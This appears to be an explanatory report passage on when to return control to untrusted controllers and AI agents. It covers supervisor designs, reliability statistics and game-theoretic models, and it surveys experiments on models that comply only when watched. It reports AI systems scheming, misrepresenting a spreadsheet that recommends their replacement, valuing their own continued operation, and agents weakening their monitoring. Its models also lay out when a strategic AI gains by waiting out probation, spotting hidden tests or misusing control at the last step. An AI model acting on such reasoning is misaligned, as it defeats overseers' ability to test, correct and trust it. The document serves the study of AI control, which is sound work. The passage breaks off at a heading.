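The untrusted controller regains control as soon as one of its actions passes the test, without having to meet a separate return condition, and loses it as soon as one fails. This resembles the Black-Box Simplex design, except that the test concerns a probability.

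The first version ignored the error from dividing a continuous range of states into a grid, so its guarantee depended partly on experiments. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) adds a check. Before estimating the risk, the supervisor rejects any action after which the simplified model might no longer match the plant closely enough. *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to plants that an opponent also influences, such as a drone following a vehicle that may try to escape.

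The three papers tested very different controllers:

| Plant | Untrusted controller | Risk budget | Safe runs without Safe-visor | Safe runs with Safe-visor | Actions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated room | Always leaves the heater off | 1% | 0% | 99.02% | 19% |
| Road with a traffic light | Alternates red and green | 0.05% | 0% | 99.958% | 9% |
| Electric motor | Trained network | 0.1% | 0% | 100% | 85% |
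| Drone following a vehicle, simulated | Random | 1% | 0% | 100% | 70% |

The heated room had to stay between 19 and 21 °C for six hours while it was −1 °C outside. Even a controller that never turned on the heater could make about a fifth of the decisions without exceeding the 1% failure budget. But the safety advisor alone failed in 0.82% of runs, which left only 0.18 percentage points for any risk added by the untrusted controller. The budget also covers only one run, so after 100 runs with a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

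The trained network performed much worse in a real flight than in simulation, which the researchers attribute to differences between the real drone and the model used in training. One supervisor accepted only 2.5% of the network's east–west actions, and another accepted only 8% of its north–south actions. The supervisors kept the drone within its limits, whereas the network alone let it stray outside them. But the supervisors rejected more than nine in ten of the network's actions, so it hardly regained control.

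The budget takes less running time away from a good controller than a timed restart does, because it never interrupts the controller while its actions are safe. But the budget needs more trusted equipment. The supervisor has to run at every step, using a table of how the plant responds to each action, and the untrusted controller must not be able to alter the supervisor or the table. With a timed restart, only the timer and the stored software must withstand an attack while the untrusted controller is in charge.

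### Where the guarantees can fail

A hostile controller that can stop the timer can stay in control indefinitely. Abdi and colleagues put the timer on a separate microcontroller whose only connection accepts a new setting after a restart. The tracking design relies on a hypervisor, a small verified program that runs on the same processor as the other software and controls what that software can do. This design needs no separate microcontroller, but a flaw in the hypervisor or the processor could give the attacker control of the timer.

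The calculation also needs true sensor readings. An attacker who falsifies readings inside the software after isolation can't affect it, but one who deceives the sensor itself can. For example, if the rover is standing still 5 m from the obstacle and a tampered sensor reads 20 m, the computer sets a safe window of 1.6 s. Under full acceleration, the rover would hit the obstacle after 1.4 s, at about 7 m/s. Abdi and colleagues exclude such cases, including jammed satellite navigation.

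Errors in the plant model can be just as serious. On a slope that pulls the rover forward at 2 m/s², the rover can accelerate at 7 m/s² but brake at only 3 m/s². Accelerating fully for two seconds and then braking to a stop takes about 47 m, instead of 20 m on level ground. The quadrotor's designers deferred handling disturbances and model errors to later work.

The calculation can miss harm that builds up slowly, even with a perfect model. Suppose the goods in the warehouse spoil after a total of 100 hours above 28 °C. A hostile controller could keep the room near 29 °C for much of the day, with interruptions at each restart. The room would never leave its permitted range, but the goods would spoil after enough days.

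Engineers could count warm hours as part of the plant's state and limit them to 100. The safety controller can cool the room, but it can't undo hours already spent above 28 °C, so each warm spell would shorten the longest window the complex controller could still be given. Once no window remained, the complex controller could not regain control. When harm accumulates and can't be reversed, the designer has to limit the total harm as well as how long the controller holds control after each return.

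### Harm that takes effect at once

An insulin overdose from the artificial pancreas acts slowly but is irreversible. A hostile controller's safe window would end once the pump had delivered the largest extra dose the patient could tolerate, even if the patient still felt well. The controller could not safely have another full window until the patient's body had used up that dose.

No window is safe if the controller can leak a secret during it. Let the state be 0 while the secret is still inside the system and 1 once it has left. A controller with access to both the secret and the network can change the state from 0 to 1 with a single command. The first of Abdi and colleagues' conditions requires that no possible command make this change before the next restart is complete, so any window long enough to send the secret violates it. A safety controller cannot change the state back to 0, however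 quickly it takes over.

The warehouse's long safe window keeps the overhead of timed restarts low, but it also gives an intruder time to steal data. In 6,235 s, an intruder with a connection of just one megabit per second could send out about 780 megabytes of files. The restart would remove the intruder's software and the room would never overheat, but the files would already be stolen. Abdi and colleagues say their guarantee covers physical damage, not stolen information. More frequent restarts might interrupt some thefts, but a password takes almost no time to send.

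Checking each action separately is more promising, because a supervisor can stop a message before it is sent. But the Safe-visor calculation requires the probability that an action will lead to harm. Zhong and colleagues could calculate this for the heated room from a table of 2,000 temperatures and 25 heater settings. There is no comparable table of what people might do with a file after they receive it.

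A delay can create some of the missing inertia. If a trusted component holds every outgoing message for an hour, someone has an hour to cancel it. The delay helps only if that person can recognise a harmful message in time, and it makes the controller useless for anything urgent. For an AI agent that can read files and send messages, limiting how long it has control is therefore a poor substitute for limiting what it can access.

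## What good behaviour proves when the controller wants control back

Engineers can use probation to decide whether a controller should regain control, or an AI agent its access to files and networks. During probation, they limit or closely watch the system's operation and count its failures. How much a clean record proves depends on whether the controller fails by accident or strategically chooses when to fail.

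### Controllers that fail by accident

Suppose a controller fails each trial independently with probability *p*. The probability of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After *n* clean trials, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This limit is 1% after 300 clean trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million clean trials.

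A short probation can miss a real fault. Phan and colleagues' rover network still met the override condition in 8 of 1,000 runs after its retraining. A network with that failure rate has a 9% chance of completing 300 runs without an override.

It takes fewer trials to show that a repair has helped than to show that it has helped a lot. *Is Parallel Programming Hard, And, If So, What Can You Do* (2017), a programming textbook, considers a fault that appears in 10% of runs. If the fix did nothing, 44 clean runs in a row would have only a 1% chance of happening. For a fault that appears in 30% of runs, 13 clean runs are enough to show some improvement, but showing a tenfold improvement takes about 152. The book takes the 44 clean runs to mean that the fix worked with 99% probability, but that probability also depends on how often such fixes work. If only one in ten does, it is 92%.

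### Counting again after a failure

A controller being tested after an override has often failed at least once. Engineers might repair the fault, reset the count of clean trials to zero and require the original number again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites a more cautious rule from Littlewood and Wright (1997), which is to keep the old count, include the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing.

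Suppose the aim is a 99.01% chance that the software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. If every failure rate is equally likely at the outset, then after *k* successes and no failures, the probability of *m* more successes is

(*k* + 1) / (*k* + *m* + 1)

This reaches the target after 4,602 successes. Each failure then adds roughly as many trials again:

| Failures so far | Total trials, all failure rates equally likely | Total trials, least favourable assumptions |
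|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The last column uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only how likely the failure rate is to be below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution that fits those three probabilities.

A single failure can make the target permanently unreachable. The least favourable distribution puts all of the lowest range's probability on a failure rate of exactly zero, which one failure rules out. However many successes follow, the calculation can establish only that the failure rate is no higher than the top of the middle range. If the assessor has set that boundary above about 1 in 4,600, no number of successes is enough.

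Assuming that the repair changed nothing is too pessimistic if the repair worked. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research that instead assumes a change was an improvement and carries over evidence from before it. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method by Bishop and colleagues for deploying autonomous vehicles in stages. Each stage depends on a cautious estimate of the chance that the vehicles will operate without failure for a limited period. The early stages expose few people to risk, and safe operation during them provides evidence for the next stage. The same method would suit a controller that regains its authority in steps, provided its failures are accidental.

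### Clean records with another explanation

All these calculations assume independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, *x* is the overall probability of failure and *λ* is the probability that a failure is followed by another. When *λ* = *x*, the trials are independent. When *λ* = 1, every trial has the same outcome as the first, so a thousand trials without a failure provide no more evidence than one.

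Because of this possibility, a long clean record can reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 trials, and needs it to fail at most once in 10,000. Clean trials raise the assessor's confidence at first. But a system that fails once in 100,000 trials has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure, while a system whose trial results are perfectly correlated will pass them all if it passed the first. As the record grows, perfect correlation becomes the better explanation, and the assessor's confidence that the system is reliable enough falls.

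If the system might have no faults at all, confidence does not fall, but it stops rising at

*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *b*)*φ*<sub>2</sub>)

where *θ* is the initial probability that the system is free of faults, *φ*<sub>2</sub> is the initial probability that its trials are positively correlated, and *b* is the highest acceptable failure rate. With *θ* = 70%, *φ*<sub>2</sub> = 10% and *b* = 1 in 10,000, the limit is 87.5%. Going further takes a different kind of evidence, because both remaining explanations predict the same clean record.

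Salako and Zhao mention innocent causes, such as tests that are easier than real use, or a checking program that misses failures. They also find that a few isolated failures can eventually lead to more confidence than a perfect record, because the failures show that outcomes vary. This finding would not help with a strategic controller, which could make a few harmless mistakes on purpose.

### Adding a strategic controller

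Suppose engineers think there is an 80% chance that a controller is sound, a 10% chance that it is faulty and fails in 1% of trials, and a 10% chance that it is strategic. A sound controller never fails, and a strategic one never misbehaves during probation. The controller then completes 300 clean trials.

A faulty controller has a 0.99<sup>300</sup> = 4.9% chance of such a record, while the other two are certain to produce it. Out of 1,000 controllers with these odds, about 905 pass: 800 sound, 5 faulty and 100 strategic.

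| Type | Before | After 300 clean trials | After an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| Faulty | 10% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Strategic | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The clean record almost rules out an ordinary fault, but it makes a strategic controller slightly more likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two explanations by how much more probable the evidence is under one than the other. A sound controller and a strategic one would both be certain to produce a clean record, so ruling out a fault makes both more likely and leaves the odds between them at eight to one.

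This limits what probation can justify. Suppose returning control to a sound controller brings a benefit *B*, and returning it to a strategic one causes a loss *L*. Leaving faulty controllers aside, returning control is worthwhile only if 0.8*B* is greater than 0.1*L*, so *L* must be less than eight times *B*. If *L* were 20 times *B*, even a million clean trials would not justify returning control. The engineers would need other evidence about whether the controller is strategic, for example from examining how it was trained or what happens inside it.

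The example depends on the strategic controller never misbehaving on probation. If it misbehaved in 1% of trials, the record would expose it as quickly as it exposes a faulty one. The strength of a clean record as evidence therefore depends on whether a strategic controller has reason to wait until probation ends before misbehaving.

### When waiting pays

Let *g* be what the controller would gain from misuse now, by whatever standard guides its choices, and *G* what it would gain from misuse after a full return of control. Probation lasts *n* more steps. The controller discounts the future by a factor *δ* per step, so a gain of 1 in the next step is worth *δ* today. Misuse after probation is then worth *δ*<sup>*n*</sup>*G* today, and the controller waits if

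*δ*<sup>*n*</sup>*G* > *g*

Taking logarithms gives

*n* < ln(*G*/*g*) / ln(1/*δ*)

| Gain after full return compared with now (*G*/*g*) | Longest wait, *δ* = 0.99 | Longest wait, *δ* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| 10 | 229 steps | 2,301 steps |
| 100 | 458 steps | 4,603 steps |
| 1,000 | 687 steps | 6,904 steps |

In principle, a long enough probation makes a strategic controller reveal itself early, while it can still do little harm. With *G*/*g* = 100 and *δ* = 0.99, 500 steps would be long enough, but the 300 clean trials in the earlier example would not.

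Patience affects the length of the wait far more than the size of the prize does. Making the prize ten times larger adds 229 steps at *δ* = 0.99, but raising *δ* to 0.999 makes every wait about ten times as long. The discount factor can also represent the risk of replacement. If there is a 1% chance at every step that engineers will replace the controller, even a controller that is indifferent to delay should use *δ* = 0.99. But if replacement is unlikely and the controller is indifferent to delay, *δ* is close to 1 and no practical probation is long enough.

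The formula also shows a weakness of shadow mode. The plant does not carry out the controller's commands in this mode, so a strategic controller gains nothing from a bad command. Its *g* is therefore zero, and it waits however long the probation lasts. Shadow mode is still a safe way to find accidental faults.

Economists have studied this pattern for decades. In Joel Sobel's 1985 work, an enemy has reason to act like a friend because doing so creates better opportunities later, and the partnership lasts until someone exploits it for gain. Each of the following four measures changes one part of this calculation.

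### Returning less control

The most direct remedy is to lower *G*. If full control is worth only twice as much to a strategic controller as its current limited control, the longest wait at *δ* = 0.99 falls from 458 steps to 69.

A working Simplex decision module already prevents the rover's controller from causing collisions, even after a full return of control. Any remaining *G* comes from harms the module does not check for, such as worn brakes or leaked data. Capping those harms would also restrict a sound controller.

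Engineers can reduce that loss by raising the stakes gradually. If the gain available from misuse grows by a factor *r* at each step, misuse *t* steps from now is worth (*δr*)<sup>*t*</sup>*g*, so misuse now is worth more than misuse later as long as *r* is less than 1/*δ*. With *δ* = 0.99, the stakes can rise by 1% per step. They take about 458 steps to grow a hundredfold, but the controller's authority over that time averages about 21 times its initial level, instead of staying at the lowest level throughout.

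Economic theory supports starting small. *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who do not know each other's intentions and choose how much to stake on their relationship over time. In the best arrangements, the stakes generally start low and grow, and the partners' behaviour quickly separates the trustworthy from the untrustworthy. Starting small lets two trustworthy partners cooperate however pessimistic they are at first. An online experiment in *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* compared equal stakes in every period with three schedules that started small. The party deciding how far to trust the other earned more with the gradual schedules.

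The schedule works only if the engineers keep to it. After 100 clean steps, they might feel safe enough to restore full authority at once. A strategic controller that expects this has to wait only 100 steps, so it has good reason to behave until then. The engineers also need to know roughly how patient the controller is. If the schedule rises by 1% per step, a controller with *δ* = 0.999 has a reason to wait until the stakes stop rising.

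### Tests that look like real use

A controller that knows it is on probation knows that engineers are testing it. Tests are more useful if they continue after engineers return control and the controller cannot tell them from real opportunities to misbehave. For an AI agent, such a test might be a password that appears to open a bank account but only alerts the engineers.

Tests of this kind have to resemble the rare chance to do serious harm, since a strategic controller can afford to handle ordinary tasks well. Suppose there are 99 false opportunities for each real one. If the controller cannot tell them apart and takes the first it sees, it has a 99% chance of exposing itself without causing harm. The protection weakens as the controller gets better at recognising tests:

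| Share of tests the controller recognises | Chance that an apparently real opportunity is a test |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 9% |

The table assumes that the controller never mistakes a real opportunity for a test. Under that assumption, a controller that recognises nine tests in ten gains little, but one that recognises 999 in 1,000 largely defeats the method. Experiments are needed to measure how well AI models can recognise tests.

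Hidden tests also lower the value of waiting. If the controller gains nothing from an attempt during a test, a 91% chance that an opportunity is a test reduces an expected gain of 100 to about 9. The longest wait at *δ* = 0.99 then falls from 458 steps to about 220. If the tests deter the controller from ever taking an opportunity, engineers get the good behaviour they wanted but still do not know whether the controller is sound.

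Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, finds a related benefit from random inspections in markets. In his model, a seller does better in the short run by supplying poor goods, and each buyer sees what earlier buyers decided but only the seller's last few actions. Mistrust can then persist, because buyers respond so little to good quality that the seller has hardly any reason to supply it. Showing buyers a somewhat longer record may not fix this. Inspecting a small share of the goods and certifying the good ones restores the incentive, as long as nobody can forge the certificate or attach it to poor goods. Publicising only the bad results does not restore it.

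Pei's certificates describe the goods on sale now, not the seller's character. The closest equivalent for a controller is a trusted record of exactly what it did on the inspected tasks. A report that inspectors found no violation is weaker evidence, because a well-hidden violation would lead to the same report. The model also suggests that the controller must have a real chance of regaining control, because it has no incentive to behave well if it expects to stay locked out whatever it does.

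### Making imitation costly

Good behaviour might cost a strategic controller something at every step, because it has to pass up whatever it would rather do. If that cost is *c* per step, waiting pays only if

*δ*<sup>*n*</sup>*G* − *c*(1 − *δ*<sup>*n*</sup>)/(1 − *δ*) > *g*

The second term adds up the discounted losses from behaving well for *n* steps. With *g* = 1, *G* = 100 and *c* = 0.1, these losses cut the longest wait from 458 steps to 229 at *δ* = 0.99, and from 4,603 to about 683 at *δ* = 0.999. A small repeated loss therefore has the greatest effect on a patient controller, the kind that a long probation alone is least likely to expose.

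It is hard to find a test that burdens a strategic controller more than a sound one. Extra work or long delays may burden both equally. Tasks that conflict with the strategic controller's aims would distinguish them better, but engineers who knew those aims would hardly need the test. Some controllers may also lose almost nothing by behaving well. An AI agent that wants to copy one file can do a year of honest office work and lose only time.

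Retraining during probation might also make waiting less worthwhile for a controller that plans to misuse control later. Suppose each step of training on good behaviour has a 1% chance of removing the disposition to misuse control. A controller with *δ* = 0.999 should then act as though *δ* were 0.989, and its longest wait falls from 4,603 steps to about 417. This would be a large improvement, but it assumes that the training changes the disposition. Training might instead leave the disposition intact and make the controller better at imitating good behaviour.

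### Keeping control revocable

The measures so far try to expose a strategic controller or leave it little to gain. Another approach accepts that it may never reveal itself, and tries to make continued good behaviour its best choice. Let *v* be the value to the controller of one more step in control. If engineers will remove control permanently after any misuse, good behaviour is worth

*v* + *δv* + *δ*<sup>2</sup>*v* + … = *v*/(1 − *δ*)

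The controller has reason to keep behaving well if staying in control is worth more than *G*. With *v* = 1 and *δ* = 0.99, staying in control is worth 100, so a single opportunity worth 50 is not tempting. Raising *δ* to 0.999 makes staying in control worth 1,000, so patience helps here, although it made probation less effective.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies this reasoning to markets in which AI agents sell services and handle money. An agent's reputation depends on its ratings and the length of the record behind them. A better reputation brings more business, which increases both the agent's honest income and the amount it could steal. An agent that cheats can return under a new identity.

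The result depends on which of the two grows faster. Let *θ* now be the share of its business that an agent can steal, *f* its honest fee per unit of business, and *β* its discount factor. When reputations change slowly and there are no deposits, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if

*θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*)

The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee on one unit of business forever. In their simulations, Gatta and colleagues use *θ* = 0.7, *f* = 0.06 and a cost of 0.05 for returning after misconduct. Suppose *β* = 0.9, and let *V* be the amount of business the agent handles, with a maximum of 1. Honest work is worth 0.6*V* in the long run. Cheating is worth about 0.7*V* − 0.045, including the small income the agent can earn under its new identity, so it becomes the better choice once *V* exceeds about 0.45. The agent could therefore build up an excellent record and then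 cheat because the record had brought it enough business. At *β* = 0.95, honest work is worth 1.2*V*, and the agent does better by staying honest however much business it handles.

A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats can reverse the result. With a deposit of 0.2 per unit of business, cheating at *β* = 0.9 brings only 0.5*V* before the cost of returning, less than honest work does. But money held as a deposit cannot earn anything elsewhere, which Gatta and colleagues show can partly offset the benefit. Deposits also suit companies that run AI agents better than a rover's controller, which owns nothing.

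In the simulations, cheating generally benefits an agent in fewer situations if the penalty is restarting with a new identity and no record than if the agent keeps its identity and part of its reputation. A rule for restoring control should therefore erase all the credit a controller has built up if it misuses control, instead of subtracting a few points. For this to work, engineers need to recognise a controller that returns under another name.

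### How a good reputation can weaken the incentive

A secure reputation has another drawback. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports whether it is likely to succeed at a task. The user then either pays the agent a fee to do the task or does it herself. A strategic agent tries to get the fee whether or not it would succeed, and the user does not know whether the agent is honest or how able it is.

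The model has two periods, and always reporting honestly is not an equilibrium in either. If the user believed every report, she would put each failure down to bad luck. The agent could then claim high confidence in a task it expected to fail without losing her trust. (A language model placed in the agent's role claimed high confidence in 56% of such tasks.)

How much the agent exaggerates depends on how secure its reputation is, at least when the user gives it only the tasks it reports high confidence in. If one failure would cost the agent its next fee, and a hard task has a 15% chance of success, the agent always exaggerates only if the current fee is worth more to it than 85% of the next one. If its record is good enough that the user would forgive a failure, the agent always exaggerates, however much it values future fees.

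The user sees how well the agent performs only on the tasks she gives it. An agent that expects to fail a task can report low confidence so that she doesn't give it the task and see it fail. In the model, a strategic agent does this even with tasks it could do well, but only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest. A controller on probation could avoid failures in a similar way if it is allowed to hand difficult situations to the safety controller. Its record would then cover only the easier situations, so engineers should count how often it hands over control as well as how often it fails.

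Forgiveness can also lead to regular betrayal. In Pei's *Trust and Betrayals* (2020), every kind of seller gains in the short run by cheating, but buyers do not know how much. A buyer who gains *b* from good service and loses *c* from bad service will trust the seller if the chance of good service is at least *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the loss is three times the gain, this threshold is 75%.

In the equilibria that are best for a very patient seller, most kinds of seller provide good service at almost exactly that rate over the long run. They build up trust, exploit it and build it up again. Only the sellers with the least or the most to gain from cheating may behave differently. Buyers still have reason to trust, because on average they do not lose by trusting. If one betrayal in four is unacceptable, or a single betrayal does irreversible harm, the rule for returning control has to be stricter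 than one that lets the controller win back trust after every lapse.

### A last step or one very large gain

The threat of revoking control deters misuse only while the controller has future control to lose. Suppose an opportunity to misuse control, worth *G*, is available at every step. Waiting one more step is better than misusing control now if *v* + *δG* is greater than *G*, which is the same condition as before. With *v* = 1, *δ* = 0.99 and *G* = 50, the controller behaves well at every step except the last, where good behaviour is worth 1, misuse is worth 50, and there are no later steps to lose. If its term lasts 1,000 steps, it misuses control after 999 steps of good behaviour.

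Arghal and colleagues find the same effect in the second period of their model. If the user still acts on reports of high confidence, strategic agents always claim high confidence, because they have no later fee to protect.

Engineers who expect misuse at the last step could remove control one step earlier. But if the controller expects that, the earlier step becomes the last one, and the same argument applies until no safe step is left. Economic models from 1982 by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts show why trust need not collapse completely. As long as the other side is unsure whether it is facing a trustworthy player, a strategic player benefits from imitating one until near the end.

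It helps if the controller doesn't know when its control will end. Engineers can remove control before announcing the replacement, or choose the date at random. But a random date also makes each future step less valuable to the controller. With *δ* = 0.999 and a 1% chance of replacement at every step, staying in control is worth 91 instead of 1,000. An opportunity worth 100 would then tempt a controller that would have passed it up if it expected to stay indefinitely.

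One very large gain can be worth more to a controller than even a long future in control. If staying in control is worth 1,000 and an opportunity worth 5,000 appears once in ten years, the controller has reason to behave well until that opportunity comes. Its earlier refusals of small temptations are therefore poor evidence of what it will do then. More frequent tests help only if they convincingly imitate the large opportunity. Otherwise, the engineers have to keep that opportunity out of the controller's reach.

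The threat of losing control does not deter misuse that would also prevent the engineers from taking control back. The controller then gains *G* and keeps *v* at every later step, so good behaviour is never the better choice, however patient the controller is. Separate trusted hardware protects the rover's decision module from such misuse. An AI agent that can change its own monitoring may have no such barrier, and the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 could change theirs.

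## Experiments on AI models that behave differently when watched

A clean probation record can't show whether a controller is sound or is strategically waiting to misbehave, so engineers need other evidence. For AI models, some of that evidence comes from experiments that compare how a model behaves when watched and when unwatched.

### A model with a reason to stay in use

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) built a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a property so that researchers can study it. The property was scheming, which means complying when observed while pursuing other goals when unobserved. Some earlier model organisms learned from examples of deception. Others received a description of their situation in a prompt or in training documents, so critics objected that these models were acting out a script. Mitrani Hadida and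 colleagues wanted a model that had never seen an example of scheming.

The researchers started with Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone can download. They trained it on 11,298 synthetic documents describing a model that wants to give people as much help as possible over time. The fictional model values its own operation only because that lets it help in the future, and it follows rules because of their consequences. None of the documents mentioned the model being monitored. The researchers then trained Kimi on 718 examples of a model at work. A hundred of these taught it to read a file that records whether a reviewer is attached to the session. Eighty of the hundred formed pairs in which the file differed but the model acted identically, which taught Kimi what the file meant without teaching it to act on that information.

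The model then did three jobs, each with a company rule that short-changes some users:

- **Sales:** recommend the paid Pro plan to every visitor, even when the free plan suits them.
- **Coding:** save free customers' code without fixing the errors that an automatic check would catch.
- **Questions:** withhold answers to biology and cybersecurity questions or pass them to a weaker model, although the questions come from textbooks.

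A policy document warned that reviewers might look at sessions and that breaking the rule could get the model taken out of use. Every task had a watched and an unwatched version, which differed only in what the file said.

Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. They trained only on watched sessions, with four separate runs per job. The table shows how often the model followed the company rule before this training, and the gap between watched and unwatched sessions before and after it.

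| Job | Watched, before | Unwatched, before | Gap before (points) | Average gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 9.9% | 0% | 10 | 95 |
| Coding | 1.0% | 0% | 1 | 61 |
| Questions | 19.4% | 1.4% | 18 | 43 |

The gaps varied a lot around these averages. On the questions job, the gap ranged from 26 to 71 points. One coding run had a gap of only 2 points because, when training stopped, the model was not yet complying even when watched. When the researchers continued that run, the gap grew to about 50 points.

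The model's written reasoning suggests why it complied. In one sales session before the reinforcement learning, it wrote that the free plan suited a nonprofit, that a reviewer was watching, and that if it broke the rule and was taken out of use, every future visitor would lose its help. Another AI model, used as a classifier, found this kind of reasoning about oversight behind compliance in 2% to 26% of watched sessions before the training, depending on the job, and in 92% to 100% afterwards. The researchers had not yet checked the classifier against human judgements.

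Engineers who saw only the watched sessions would have been badly wrong about how the salesman behaved when unwatched. For a decision about returning control, that error matters much more than which behaviour is nicer, though many people would prefer the unwatched salesman, who recommends the cheaper plan.

### Why both policies earned the same reward

Let *c*<sub>w</sub> be the share of watched sessions in which the model complies and *c*<sub>u</sub> the share of unwatched ones. On the sales job, a session scores 1 if the model opens the checkout for the Pro plan and 0 otherwise. Every training session is watched, so the average reward is simply

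reward = *c*<sub>w</sub>

A model that always complies (*c*<sub>w</sub> = 1, *c*<sub>u</sub> = 1) and one that complies only when watched (*c*<sub>w</sub> = 1, *c*<sub>u</sub> = 0) both receive the maximum reward, because raising *c*<sub>u</sub> adds no reward. Training can still change *c*<sub>u</sub>, but only as a side effect of changing *c*<sub>w</sub>, since the same weights produce both watched and unwatched behaviour.

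The side effect on unwatched sessions depends on why the model complies. More compliance under observation should carry over if the model complies to follow the rule, which is the same in unwatched sessions, but not if it complies because a reviewer might have it taken out of use. On the sales job, fear of removal was the reason in 71% of the few compliant sessions before reinforcement learning. Training reinforced the successful attempts together with the reasoning that led to them.

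The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task and favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight score the same, it discards the group. So once the model complies in every watched sales session, it gets no further correction from training, whatever it does when unwatched.

Longer training sometimes closed the gap anyway. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues stopped each run when watched compliance levelled off, as a company might, but also tracked what happened when training continued. On the questions job, the gap had disappeared in two of the four runs by the end and shrunk in the other two. On the sales job, it stayed between 82 and 100 points. A company that measured only watched sessions could not tell which of these outcomes it had. Retraining after an override has the same problem if all of it takes place under observation.

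### The control model and the failed replications

Reinforcement learning alone did not make the model behave differently when watched. The researchers gave a control model only the hundred examples about reading the monitoring file, then put it through the same reinforcement learning. Its behavior did not differ between watched and unwatched conditions on either job. It rarely opened the file on the coding job, and it complied on the questions job whether or not anyone was watching.

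The results from the sales job are harder to interpret. Before reinforcement learning, the control had a gap of 35 points, larger than the organism's 10. Afterwards its four runs had gaps of 6, 12, 31 and 39 points. But its reasoning mostly cited the company's policy, and it complied in some unwatched sessions too. In the run with the 31-point gap, the gap had fallen to 9 points by the end of training as unwatched compliance rose. A gap can therefore mean that a model is still learning to comply everywhere, so the researchers classify motives as part of their measurement. The control also had far less training than the organism. The comparison shows that the extra training mattered, but it can't separate the effect of the documents' content from the effect of their quantity.

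The researchers repeated the sales experiment on other models, with mixed results:

| Model | Result on the sales job |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Gap of 96 to 100 points in three runs of four; the fourth stopped early at 13 and later reached 87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Gap of 31 points before reinforcement learning and 25 after, so no amplification |
| Nemotron Nano and Lightning | Rarely opened the file; almost no gap before reinforcement learning |
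| Nemotron Super | Gap of 27 points before reinforcement learning, but complied in about 59% of unwatched sessions |
| Nemotron Ultra | Small gap after reinforcement learning, with policy as the main motive |

Even the Qwen3.8-27B result is not clear-cut. The researchers classified the reasoning in two of its runs, and in one the model complied mostly because of the policy. They had tuned the documents and settings for Kimi, which may explain some of the failures and means the recipe can't be assumed to work on any given model.

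### What a built model can show about ordinary ones

The 43% to 95% figures don't measure how common this behaviour is. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose the traits because scheming would follow from them, and they worded the requests in each job to bring out as much of that reasoning as possible. They showed that a model can acquire a few traits that look harmless, go through training that never rewards scheming, and end up behaving well only when observed.

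The researchers argue that companies' ordinary training could produce those traits, since training for helpfulness might produce a model whose goal is to maximise help, and training on long tasks rewards a model for not being shut down. The arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

On thirteen standard safety benchmarks, the organism scored much like the original Kimi. On one benchmark, it complied with 5.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 0.3% for the original, but reinforcement learning reversed this increase. It was also less honest under pressure, and reinforcement learning on the sales job made that worse. The researchers think a developer would probably not have discarded the model over these differences. After reinforcement learning, they ran the benchmarks on only one run per model, from the sales job.

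The behaviour carried over to jobs a model had not been trained on. In all 24 combinations of model and new job, the model complied more when watched, by an average of 42 to 92 points depending on the pair of jobs. The behaviour did not carry over to a rather different kind of temptation that another group had devised for ordinary models.

### Ordinary models in tempting situations

Hopman and colleagues (2026) tested unmodified AI agents and, as Mitrani Hadida and colleagues report, found that scheming was rare and brittle without adversarial prompting. In one of their scenarios, an agent summarises a spreadsheet that recommends replacing the agent. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 never misrepresented the recommendation in 100 runs each, and Gemini 3 Pro misrepresented it in 3% of runs.

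"Brittle" means that the behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. When Hopman and colleagues added a short passage meant to encourage agency, the rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose to about 90%. Grok 4's rate was 48% with a reworded version of the passage, while Claude Opus 4.1 stayed at about 5% with a similar one. So some models were capable of the behaviour but rarely showed it under ordinary instructions.

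The model misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of runs before reinforcement learning and in 4.5% to 11% afterwards. Its stated reason was usually disruption to the executives it served, and seldom its own survival. Learning to comply in the sales job only when watched had evidently not made it scheme in general.

Zero failures in 100 runs is evidence against assuming that every capable model would misbehave given the opportunity, but it is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, or 300 failures in 10,000 similar tasks. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. In the spreadsheet scenario, a judge model found that the original Kimi and the control recognised an alignment test in 6% to 23% of runs, compared with at most 1% for the organism.

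Research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had similar results and the same weakness. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. Reporting on further sabotage tests, AISI said it could not rule out that the models were behaving differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

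### Recognising an evaluation

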